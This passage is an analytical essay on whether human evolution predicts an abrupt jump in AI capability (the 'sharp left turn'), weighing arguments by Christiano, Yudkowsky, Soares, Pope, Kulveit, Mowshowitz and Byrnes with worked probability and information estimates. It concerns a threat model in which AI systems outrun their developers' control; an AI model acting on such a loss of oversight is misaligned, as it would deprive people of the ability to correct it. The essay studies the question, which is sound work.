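In 2018 Christiano offered an explanation of the human jump that predicts no such jump in AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes it at length, calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

Technology, science and accumulated culture are of little use in a chimpanzee's way of life. Evolution therefore did little to make chimpanzees good at these things, even if some simple change to their brains would have made them much better at them. Our own ancestors' circumstances changed so that such abilities became an advantage, and selection then improved them quickly. On this account, evolution made steady progress at whatever it was selecting for at the time, and we see a jump when we judge the results by abilities that had mostly not been selected for.

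Christiano thinks ordinary technology behaves the same way, because features that nobody has been optimising often change quickly once people start to optimise them. A car maker that has always competed on price might halve the noise of its engines within a few years of buyers starting to care. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the start, so they should make each easy improvement in usefulness as soon as they can find it, rather than leaving many to be made at once. An AI with resources similar to a chimpanzee's would then be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

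This explanation weakens the evolutionary evidence even if nobody can show that it is correct. Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps, and is sure that evolution would then have produced one. If intelligence in fact improves smoothly, a jump could still appear because selection pressures changed. Call the chance of that p. Seeing the human jump then changes the odds to:

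odds of inherent jumps = (0.1 / 0.9) × (1 / p)

Confidence rises from 10% to about 27% if p is 0.3, and to about 92% if p is 0.01. Two people who agree on every fact about hominids can therefore draw very different conclusions, depending on how likely they thought Christiano's explanation was beforehand.

The weak point is the inference that developers will find the easy improvements early because they want useful systems. People can want something for decades and not know how to get it. Christiano answers that intense investment makes large oversights rare, which is why he and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with only a little new technology. Christiano attributed its success to a large laboratory entering a field in which the best programs had come from individual programmers, and even then he thought it was only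 a few years ahead of trend. He did not expect a similar advance in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

Yudkowsky accepted part of this in his 2021 reply to Christiano's essay. He agreed that the path should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for general ability, because evolution wasn't optimising for it in either chimpanzees or humans. His examples were GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which both covered more kinds of problem than an animal at a comparable stage of evolution, though less deeply.

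But he thought Christiano had explained only the timing. Selection for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also build a nuclear power station, although none of our ancestors had practised metallurgy or nuclear physics. Since natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, there must be some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain that opens up a huge range of subjects at once. Changing selection pressures may explain why this addition appeared when it did, but it was possible whatever the pressures were, and AI developers might come across it just as suddenly.

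Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano had offered no curve of his own. Christiano's essay gave reasons why the human case might not apply, then returned to smooth progress as the default. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete description of an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build something much more powerful in that time. He added that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have often deserve a low prior probability, which means a small p in the formula above.

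Christiano's explanation, like Yudkowsky's, assumes that a simple change to chimpanzees could make them much better at technology. They disagreed about whether AI developers would still have missed such a change by the time it could make a large difference. Christiano predicted that designers would accept slower and more expensive systems to get generality as early as possible, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky called something close to this "very plausibly true", but replied that somebody could then give the weak system a hundred times as much computing power, so the jump would come from scaling rather than from the discovery itself.

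Another of Christiano's objections concerns the idea that inner learners outrun their makers. He said that when one process overtakes another, we should expect the two to be about equally fast at that point. By this reasoning, cultural change was only as fast as genetic change when it overtook it, rather than infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history the two had been equally fast, and nobody can give a date.

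A small example shows what follows if Christiano is right. Suppose training adds one unit of ability a year, while a system's own learning adds 0.1 units in the first year and twice as much each year after that. The total gains each year are then 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2. The system's own learning overtakes training in the fifth year, and the gains grow steadily larger without a sudden jump. If the doubling took a day instead of a year, the same curve would look like a sudden jump. So even if a system's own learning always overtakes training eventually, the transition is abrupt only if the system is already improving quickly when that happens.

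Crows, octopuses and chimpanzees all learn within a lifetime, but none has outpaced natural selection as humans have. The third premise therefore needs a threshold that only hominids crossed, and we have only one example from which to infer where it lies. Yudkowsky had earlier warned against such inferences, arguing that when everyone finds a different "obvious" comparison for a new situation, they are probably extrapolating across too large a gap.

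He does argue that our species is more than a lucky outlier. If intelligence ran into strongly diminishing returns, he says, we should see several species close behind the leader, just as many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the others. But our species did have close competitors. Several human species were alive at once until about 40,000 years ago, and the disappearance of the others makes the gap look wider today than evolution made it.

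### Would we have noticed if it was a fluke?

The argument assumes that we can learn how hard it is to produce intelligence from the fact that natural selection produced it. If a slow process without foresight could produce it, the task can't be very hard. But any being that asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so it will find that evolution succeeded there even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion trillion. Philosophers call this an observer-selection effect.

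Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed the problem in 2012. The answer depends partly on how we reason about our own existence. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Worlds where intelligence evolves easily therefore get more weight, and the original inference largely survives. The self-sampling assumption, on which we should reason as if we were a random member of the actual observers, gives such worlds no extra weight, so intelligence could be hard to evolve without our existence revealing it. Even then, evidence from outside our ancestry helps. Octopuses and birds evolved complex learning and memory separately from mammals, and our existence did not require them to.

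Timing provides another clue, which Yudkowsky explains with an analogy. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks in a row. Every lock takes much longer than five hours on average, so almost everyone fails. The few who succeed will have spent nearly the same time on a lock that usually takes ten hours as on one that usually takes a hundred. This is because they had to open every lock unusually fast, and a very hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in such a short window. If all five locks are hard enough, successful lockpickers spend an average of 50 minutes on each and have an average of 50 minutes left at the end.

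Hard steps in evolution should likewise spread out across a planet's history, however difficult each of them was. Take five hard steps and a habitable period of five billion years. On average there would be more than 800 million years before each step, and the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

That is one chance in two hundred. The origin of life and the rise of complex cells are good candidates for hard steps. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans happened too fast to be a likely one, so Yudkowsky concludes that it was about as easy as it looks. Even our evolution from the ancestors we shared with mice, which he puts at about fifty million years, was probably too fast to include a hard step.

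This protects the claim that matters most for an abrupt transition, that the step from ape to human was short. But it assumes that evolution had the planet's whole lifetime to take each step. If conditions that favoured large-brained apes last only a few million years wherever they occur, the final step could have been quick and very unlikely. The calculation also provides little evidence about how likely apes were to evolve.

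A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Animals have almost never evolved freely turning wheels, because half-finished versions are useless, but a person can picture the whole wheel and build it. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should find no step towards intelligence harder than natural selection did. Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us, so he would be astonished if AI took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach ours. He makes an exception for the possibility that machines might match *Homo erectus* by some quite different route, as chess programs overtook people without thinking like them. Language models did take a different route, learning from text to write essays and computer programs before any robot had the hands and balance of an ape. The lengths of the stages in hominid evolution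 are therefore a doubtful guide to the lengths of the stages in their development.

### What would show that gradient descent can do it

In a weak sense, gradient descent has already produced inner learners, since a language model can use what it has just read in a conversation. But the argument depends on an inner learner that improves across many subjects much faster than gradient descent improves it.

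One reason to expect a smaller gap in AI than in biology is that gradient descent, as Yudkowsky noted, stores patterns at a far higher rate than evolution adds genes. Natural selection can add very little information to a genome in each generation, so an animal has to learn most of the details of its life for itself. A trained model, by contrast, starts with an enormous amount of knowledge already in its weights, which leaves less for its own learning to add. Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion, that gradient descent had provided another way to gain ability in some subjects and that the deeper kind of generality might still be to come.

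Developers could look for that kind of generality directly. Some save snapshots of a model during training and could test each one on subjects that the training left out. A sudden rise in scores across many of those subjects at once, after a little extra training, would support the hominid argument. So would a model with frozen weights that kept improving in use, faster than retraining could improve it. Scores in those subjects that rose only in step with computing power and data would count against the argument.

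Soares says two things could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence that showed the model of a sharp left turn to be wrong. The other is an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without one, but he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them. He also admits that people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late, because most of the warning signs he expects are already visible.

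Smooth progress so far is some evidence against an abrupt transition, though people disagree about how much. In the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse*, one reader argued that abilities would probably keep scaling predictably unless someone found a big improvement in algorithms or let AI improve itself without people. Developers would then gain experience from each generation of models that they could use for the next. Someone replied that this amounted to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet, but acknowledged that this restatement was uncharitable.

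The reply is partly right, but a long run of smooth progress should still make a jump seem somewhat less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a jump in the next ten generations of models, equally likely in each. After five generations without a jump, the chance of one in the remaining five is a third. People who expect the jump only when AI reaches human generality would lower their estimate much less, because they didn't expect one in most of those five generations anyway.

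Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that gradient descent had not yet generalised much beyond subjects with massive datasets. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof, although nobody had published a solution that the model could have learned from. This resembles Soares's example of rocket engineers, who succeeded at something they had not been selected for. But developers had trained their models on mathematics for years, whereas natural selection never rewarded anyone for rocketry. Outer optimisation also continued during the agents' work, since OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

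We can't infer from such results alone whether the underlying ability jumped. A proof either works or fails, so a model that improves a little each month may solve no famous problems for years and then several in one summer. Partial scores on many unsolved problems, taken from every snapshot of a model in training, would be much better evidence.

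## Whether culture explains the human jump

Pope accepts that humans made a sudden leap, but attributes it to a cause that AI development lacks. In his account, our ancestors' brains improved steadily, and no individual suddenly became a far better learner. He thinks the leap came when people began to pass on much of what they had learned, which had previously been lost when they died. If he is right, the human case does not support the claim that a good inner learner will generally improve faster than the optimiser that made it. His essay won first prize in a 2023 contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and two detailed replies appeared within days.

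### Learning that died with the learner

In a species whose members learn but teach their young nothing, each animal's brain makes a vast number of small changes as it learns where the food is and which neighbours to avoid. These changes are lost when the animal dies. Selection only slightly changes which genes are common, so the next generation starts with almost the same brains as the last. Even after a thousand generations of learning, the species has kept only the changes in its genes.

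Human children also have to learn nearly everything, but they learn much of it from people who already know it. Pope compares this to distillation, in which one AI model is trained on another's outputs. Each generation learns from better material than the last one did, even if its brains are no better.

Pope argues that a slightly better brain made little difference to what a species could do as long as each lifetime's learning was lost. Learning within a lifetime had always been fast, and once some of it lasted, later learning could build on it. Ability could then rise sharply while brains kept improving at their old pace. AI developers need to predict how much they gain from a somewhat larger or better-designed model, and Pope thinks the equivalent gain in hominids was smooth.

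### Counting the updates

Pope supports this with a rough sum. Suppose a brain makes only two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that natural selection makes one. Suppose also that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture. That still leaves about 126,000 updates per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

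The retained share is a guess, and so is the assumption that one generation of selection is worth a single brain update. Changing both gives a wide range of answers:

| Share of learning that lasts | Culture's speed relative to genes, if a generation of selection is worth one brain update | The same, if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million | 12,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
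| 1 in a million | 1,260 | 1.3 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.3 | 0.001 |

Culture stays ahead even under very pessimistic assumptions about how much people retain, but the size of its lead is very uncertain because the calculation counts updates, which differ greatly in how much useful information they carry. Most of what a brain records is of no use to anyone else, such as where the person slept last night. People in the same band also learn many of the same things, so a thousand brains don't produce a thousand times as much knowledge as one. A generation of selection, meanwhile, draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population and can shift many genes at once. Pope expects that correcting for information per update would widen culture's lead, because a brain probably learns more from each update than evolution does. Nobody has measured the information in either kind of update in units that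 would allow a reliable comparison.

The same calculation also implies that an animal that passed on just a millionth of what it learned would have a culture more than a thousand times faster than its genes. Many animals probably pass on that much, yet none has made a jump like the human one.

### Repeating the human case in AI

According to Pope, a developer would have to do three things to get a jump by the same mechanism. The developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose training objective left out what the developer wanted, just as the brain's reward and prediction systems leave out reproductive success. The developer would also have to give this learner about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and run it without supervision, just as evolution never intervenes when an animal is learning the wrong thing.

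Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability. A given amount of computing power produces more ability in one large training run than in millions of tiny ones whose results are thrown away. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power than the final run. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 combined used as much computing power as that run, and he found no reason in published experiments with two-level training to expect a huge imbalance between the loops.

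Developers waste some computing when they train a new model from scratch, but not much, because each model takes far more computing than the last. If each model takes ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together took about 11% as much as the newest. If each takes three times as much, the earlier ones together took half as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work perfectly would help, but it would not speed up progress a thousandfold.

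A bigger loss happens after training, as Jan Kulveit points out in one of the two replies, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). His test is to explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new chat window and see whether the model still knows it. A person would, but a model with frozen weights loses what it worked out in a conversation, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. One of Pope's readers later asked whether very long chains of reasoning on hard problems nearly meet his three conditions. Another replied that there are two differences: trainers can reward the content of the reasoning itself, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes, and a model keeps its trained knowledge when a chain of reasoning ends.

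Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate the size of this loss. Suppose developers train a model on 30 trillion tokens and users then run 10 trillion a day through it. Each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use, so the computing spent on use overtakes training after nine days and reaches about 40 times as much within a year. Much of that would be routine work with nothing worth keeping. Even if all of it were valuable, a factor of 40 is far smaller than a billion, so Pope seems right that AI has no reserve of wasted learning comparable to evolution's. Still, a developer who found a good way to keep what a model works out in use might see a large gain in a single generation of models. Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle already recovers a little of this loss from one product.

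### What other animals pass on

Pope wrote that animals can pass information to the next generation only through their genes. Kulveit calls this account somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals also pass things on through imitation and teaching, conditions in the womb, hormones, useful microbes, chemical marks that affect how genes work, and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. So many species pass things on without genes that it would be odd if doing so offered a huge benefit that none of them gained before humans did.

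Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which would be a large share to devote to copying a parent's movements. But macaques have these neurons and seem to imitate each other very little, which weakens the example.

Recent research supports Kulveit's broader point. The standard example is Imo, a young macaque who in 1953 began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes how the habit changed as it spread. Within a decade the monkeys were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging private pools where thieves couldn't see them. The paper also reports its own finding that a bee can learn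 from others something it could not have worked out for itself. Humpback whale songs also spread between groups and grow more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024).

Many animals therefore have culture, meaning habits that they learn from each other and keep up over time. Cumulative culture is more demanding. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it as a ratchet, in which each innovation builds on earlier ones until the group can do things that no individual could have invented. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal culture and other kinds of non-genetic inheritance. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate copying is unique to humans, although researchers had long thought that only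 humans had cumulative culture.

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, however, calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals limited, circumstantial and contested, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the question as open. But this dispute is about whether animals build on what they copy. It is well established that animals copy, so Pope's sentence about genes is false as he wrote it.

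### Why animal cultures stop

Pope replied to Kulveit that the animals' other channels were already full. A full channel gives each generation the same head start. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation. A channel that always carries 50 units brings the total to 150 after 100 generations and 250 after 200. A culture that adds five new units every generation brings the total to 600 and 1,200 over the same periods. The full channel leaves the growth rate at one unit per generation, while the accumulating culture raises it to six.

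This also resolves the awkward consequence of Pope's calculation, because a species that keeps passing on the same millionth of its learning gains nothing over time. It fits Morgan and Feldman's conclusion too. Morgan told SciTechDaily that animal cultures and other forms of non-genetic inheritance do accumulate, but run into constraints and stop, whereas human culture "never has to stop".

However, a culture can stop growing even when its members could still pass on more. Homing pigeons improve their routes over successive generations as inexperienced birds fly with experienced ones. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this in simulated birds without sophisticated communication or thought. No route can be shorter than a straight line, so the improvement has to end however much one pigeon can teach another.

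Improving on copied behaviour can also take more effort than it is worth. *The refinement paradox* reports a tournament between strategies for learning from others. Strategies that tried to refine copied behaviour generally did badly where the existing behaviour was still crude, and the best performers refined only when the likely gain justified the effort. Judging when to refine may take abilities that few animals have. Kulveit likewise thinks that monkeys could already learn as much from their parents as their brains could take in, and that passing on more was not worth the effort.

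These explanations have different implications for AI. If animals were held back because they could pass on little information, Pope can answer that developers already pass enormous amounts of text to their models. But passing on more information isn't enough if what animals lacked was the ability to judge and improve what they copied. Byrnes makes this objection in *Sharp left turn discourse*, arguing that scientific progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains the sharing at length and leaves out the rest. Byrnes still agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to how AI training will go.

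### Culture as a second search

Kulveit suggests a different history, in which culture was first a new search process and the extra learning that people pass on came later. People copy ideas from one another with changes, and some ideas spread better than others, so ideas evolve as genes do. This process runs on many brains at once, continues after they die and works much faster than natural selection. It could have found fire, language and trade one after another, and each would have made learning from others more worthwhile.

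Cultural accumulation can start abruptly. Suppose everyone who knows a trick teaches it to 0.9 other people on average. A new trick then reaches about ten people before it dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round of teaching alone reaches more than 100 people, and the number keeps growing. A slight improvement in memory or speech could move a species from the first case to the second without a large change in any individual brain.

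Kulveit also gives a toy example in which the width of the channel plays no part. In a fantasy world, anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their reproductive fitness by 50%. The string fits in 16 characters of text, so any ape that could copy a simple call might have room for it. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and nobody knows which one works. After a million years, somebody says the right one by accident. It would then spread through a population of 500,000 in about 65 generations if parents taught it only to their children, and faster if they also taught strangers. Measuring how much these apes could teach each other, however carefully, would have given no warning of this change.

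One of Kulveit's readers argued that only symbolic language could carry enough general knowledge to make up for what is lost at each death. Kulveit replied that this supports the case for a sudden jump, because a language is more like new software than a higher-capacity channel. Language may have been a little like the modem, which made telephone wires far more useful without anyone having to replace them. Those wires had carried voices for decades at a small fraction of their capacity.

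Laboratory work gives this some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which people in a chain each make something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, and pass it on or teach the next person. The products are more likely to improve along the chain when people can use teaching or language, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Nobody has to understand why a design works, as long as people copy the successful ones. These experiments show that language helps culture to accumulate, but they use modern humans, whose brains culture has already shaped for a very long time.

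The evidence is generally hard to interpret because our ancestors evolved for roughly ten thousand generations in a world that culture was changing. The traits that set us apart today may therefore be results of the jump rather than causes of it. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody would explain the origin of chihuahuas by saying that their wild ancestors were very harmless.

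The toy case shouldn't be taken too literally either. Another reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that people in six separate parts of the world began farming independently, within a few thousand years of each other. A single lucky accident is unlikely to have happened six times. Either these groups already shared whatever mattered most, perhaps language, or something else prepared them all, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age. Kulveit claims only that we know too little to rule out something like the toy case, and is as sceptical as Pope of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

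### Whether an explained jump is still evidence

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause doesn't apply to AI, then we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Kulveit denies that we understand the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes the inference in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that few historical comparisons share an exact mechanism with the case they are meant to inform, so Pope's standard would rule out most of them.

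Mowshowitz also finds the three conditions for a repeat of the human case too strict. He argues that an inner learner is just as powerful if its developers create it by accident. It doesn't need a billion times the optimisation of the outer loop, as long as it is better at the tasks that matter. Supervision only has to be ineffective, not absent. Pope replied that his list covered what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way AI could become dangerous. That is a fair answer, but it narrows his claim considerably, because an AI might jump for some other reason without meeting any of the three conditions.

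Mowshowitz's best argument starts from an imagined history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. Anyone who saw that history would surely think a sharp left turn in AI less likely. If it would have lowered our estimate, then our actual history must raise it.

Pope answered in terms of likelihoods, which amounts to choosing a value for p in the formula used for Christiano's explanation. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of inner learners produces jumps. Then p is the probability of the human jump if G is false. Pope reads Soares as putting p close to 0, which would make the human jump strong evidence for G. Pope puts p close to 1, because so much learning was going to waste under evolution that a jump was going to happen whether or not G is true. On that view, the human jump barely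 changes the odds of G.

Mowshowitz's imagined past is consistent with this. Pope thinks that past was nearly impossible. Suppose he gives it a 1% chance, starts out 10% confident in G, and would drop G entirely if it had happened. Seeing the real history should then raise his confidence in G from 10% to 10.1%. Mowshowitz is right that the real history is some evidence for G, but it makes almost no difference to someone with Pope's view of evolution, as Pope says.

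Uncertainty about the mechanism has a limited effect on confidence in G. Suppose someone is 70% confident in Pope's account and thinks that, if it is wrong and G is false, the human jump had only a 10% chance. The overall chance of a jump without G is then 73%, and confidence in G rises from 10% to 13%. With only 30% confidence in Pope's account, it rises to 23%. Kulveit's doubts therefore restore part of the argument from evolution, but the result is far from the near-certainty that some of its supporters claim.

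These probabilities are hard to judge because we already know how things turned out. Pope's account makes fast progress very likely once a species can pass on a growing body of knowledge, but it doesn't make it likely that any species would reach that point. Animals had been learning for hundreds of millions of years, and many copied each other, but only one lineage reached it. If "the jump" includes reaching that point, the chance of it without G may be well below 1.

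### Whether AI has had its cultural jump already

A reader of Kulveit's post objected to Soares's example of the Moon landing, saying that the engineers and astronauts had trained for years in skills that earlier people had slowly built up. That seems right. The reader also argued that culture was a one-time gain, and that language models can't pull ahead of us as we pulled ahead of the apes because they already learn from most of what people have written.

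Someone who accepts Pope's history can still doubt that culture explains the jump. A chimpanzee in a library has access to human culture but can't use it. A reader may need a certain level of understanding to tell good arguments from bad ones, notice what is missing and combine ideas from different fields. A model that passed that level might suddenly get much more out of the same text its predecessors were trained on. The paper aeroplane experiments are some evidence against this, since culture can accumulate without understanding, but science seems to require more understanding than basket-making does.

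Developers would also have some chance of detecting such a threshold before models reach it. Many already use models to filter and write training data, so a growing ability to recognise good text should first produce a series of smaller gains. They could also train models of increasing size on the same text and test them on problems that require combining ideas from it. If scores rose steadily with size, that would suggest that no threshold is near.

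AI agents can also build up a culture. The second team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem built on lemmas the first left behind, without anyone having to change any weights. People learn from earlier generations' books in a similar way, but the second team could use all of the earlier work at once.

Byrnes rejects the idea of a one-time gain from culture for humans too. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, he writes that someone who left 100,000 years ago and came back today would be astonished, and would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years. On that view, AI developers should care more about whether models can extend human culture without us than about whether they have received it.

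Pope's objection therefore seriously weakens one step in the argument from evolution. The accumulation of culture explains much of the speed of the human jump without any sudden change in the learner, so people can no longer infer from the jump that inner learners in general take off. This removes a reason to expect an abrupt transition, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a slow one. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither route would suddenly release an optimiser thousands of times faster than anything before it.

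Takeoff could be very fast even without that. Mowshowitz notes that farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a takeoff of a few years would count as sharp for most purposes.

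## How episode length limits what training can build

Natural selection can act on the results of an animal's whole lifetime, but AI developers usually have only a few months to train a model. The longer a system runs before developers score it, the fewer outer updates fit into that time, and the harder it is to tell which of the system's many steps led to the result. Training can therefore shape a skill that takes a minute to judge in far more detail than one that takes a month.

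### Counting episodes

Suppose a developer trains a system for a year and scores it only at the end of each episode.

| Episode length | Scored episodes in a year, one copy | With 10,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 525,600 | About 5.3 billion |
| One day | 365 | 3.65 million |
| One month | 12 | 120,000 |

Running 10,000 copies in parallel produces many more scores, but no sooner. With month-long episodes, each year the outer optimiser still gets only 12 chances to build on an earlier change, and the developer has to pay for 10,000 years of running time.

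Copies do make it easier to tell which decisions mattered. The owner in Gwern's bankruptcy example can't know which decision ruined the business, but across thousands of businesses, good decisions will be more common among the survivors.

The number of scores also limits how much information the outer optimiser receives. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a system succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

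H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

An episode scored only as a success or failure supplies one bit of information when the two are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits on average when the system succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Running 10,000 copies for a year gives 120,000 month-long episodes, which could therefore supply at most 120,000 bits (15 kilobytes, or a few pages of text), and only about 1,400 bits if success were that rare. A cruder method would keep the best of the 10,000 copies each month and discard the rest. Each selection would supply log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, for a total of about 160 bits a year.

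### Byrnes's five cases

Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of what people can. An AGI would have to take in unfamiliar material and build a growing web of ideas from it. Byrnes's five cases differ in whether the inner learner can do this by itself and where its starting knowledge comes from.

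| Case | Does the inner learner build knowledge by itself? | Where does its starting knowledge come from? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the outer loop keeps editing it during use | Everything the two loops have learned so far |
| 2 | Yes | Nowhere: it starts from scratch in every episode |
| 3 | Yes | An earlier version of the learner |
| 4 | Yes | People write it |
| 5 | Yes | The outer optimiser builds it |

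Byrnes thinks the first case is a likely path to AGI and compares it to learning within a human lifetime. In this comparison, the brain's inborn learning rule is the outer loop, and a person's current ideas and habits are the inner algorithm. The two always run together, because what someone learns in the first five minutes of working on a problem is essential to the next five. Suppose a system encounters two claims that seem to conflict: that higher prices reduce demand, and that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. In the first case, the system reconciles them the same way in training and in use. In the other four cases, gradient descent has to be able to reconcile them during training, and the inner learner has to be able to do it again, by a quite different method, after training ends.

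Human evolution belongs to the second case. An AI developer who copied it would let a learner build an understanding of the world from nothing, score the result, edit the learner's code slightly and start again. Byrnes expects each episode to take at least weeks or months, because a human brain needs many years and the first versions of an AGI would barely work. Programmers would not wait that long between small automatic edits. They would inspect each result, form a hypothesis, run smaller tests and rewrite the code themselves. An outer loop with "only dozens of bits of information" could still tune a few settings, such as the learning rate, within an algorithm that people had designed. The outer loop that trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used many gigabytes of information.

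The figure of dozens of bits applies to a developer who runs one copy, or who only picks the best of many. A developer who made full use of 10,000 copies could get thousands of times more information. Code for a simple learning algorithm can fit in 15 kilobytes, so the limit on information doesn't by itself rule out finding one. The bigger obstacle is that nearly all untested designs would fail, and a developer would learn very little about what to change from a month-long run that failed.

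Developers could shorten the episodes by carrying knowledge over from one version of the learner to the next, or by writing the starting knowledge themselves. Byrnes objects that people would then have to design the format that holds the knowledge, which would fix much of the system's design in advance and again leave the outer loop with a few settings. This objection is weaker for systems that store their knowledge in neural network weights, because developers often continue training from existing weights even though nobody designed how those weights store facts.

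In the fifth case, the outer optimiser supplies both a large stock of knowledge and the ability to extend it. Byrnes doubts that training would produce both. Suppose the task is to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. A system can succeed by learning from the book during the episode or by already knowing biology. Prior knowledge makes almost any learning task easier, so the more a system knows at the start, the less training rewards it for learning. Byrnes therefore expects developers to find it simpler to leave the outer optimiser running, as in the first case, but calls this probably the weakest part of the argument.

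Byrnes also expects an inner learner found by automatic search to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. To sort a list, it has to imitate sorting with those multiplications, which could take many orders of magnitude longer than an ordinary sorting program. Today's agents avoid some of this slowdown because they can write and run ordinary programs.

### How much a genome can specify

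Evolution couldn't build most of a person's knowledge into the genome, because the genome is too small. Byrnes compares the human genome, at under 1 gigabyte, with the more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Only part of the genome can affect what a person knows, so people must learn almost all of it during their lifetimes.

If each synapse stored one bit, the neocortex would hold 12.5 terabytes, at least 12,500 times as much as the genome. But after a reader's correction, Byrnes added that the number of synapses is a very uncertain guide to how much information they store, since a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. Byrnes still thinks the conclusion holds under very conservative assumptions. If each synapse stored only a thousandth of a bit, for example, the neocortex would hold 12.5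 gigabytes, over ten times as much as the genome.

Because the genome is small, evolution had to produce a system that learns. AI developers could copy this by limiting how much information a system starts with, but the system would then lack the knowledge that makes trained models useful from the beginning.

### How learning helps the outer search

An outer optimiser can leave some of the work to the inner learner and still benefit from what the learner finds. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this by simulating the Baldwin effect. James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution even though children don't inherit what their parents learn.

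Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene marked 1 makes the connection, one marked 0 leaves it out, and one marked ? adds a switch that the organism can set. Of the 1,048,576 possible networks, only the one with all 20 connections is useful, and a network with 19 is no better than a network with none.

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the full set-up. The population has 1,000 organisms. In the first generation, each gene is ? with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 with probability 0.25. Each organism gets up to 1,000 random guesses at its switch settings. Its fitness, which determines its chance of reproducing, is

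F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

where i is the number of guesses it needed. An organism with twenty 1s needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. One that succeeds after 500 guesses has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Offspring inherit genes from two parents, but not the switch settings that the parents found.

A single 0 gene makes success impossible, so only about three organisms in the first generation have any chance (0.75²⁰ × 1,000 ≈ 3). Those three typically have about 13 switches, and an organism with 13 switches has about an 11% chance of finding the right settings. The few that succeed leave far more offspring. After 50 generations, no 0 genes remained, and about 55% of genes were 1s and 45% were still ?s. The average organism had eleven 1s and nine switches, for an expected fitness of about 11.6. Without learning, 50 generations produce only 50,000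 organisms, each with less than a one-in-a-million chance of having every gene correct, so average fitness should stay near 1.

Learning helps because each additional correct gene reduces the number of guesses an organism needs. Selection can then favour partly correct genomes, instead of only the fully correct one. In training terms, the outer optimiser gets a graded score where the result would otherwise almost always be failure.

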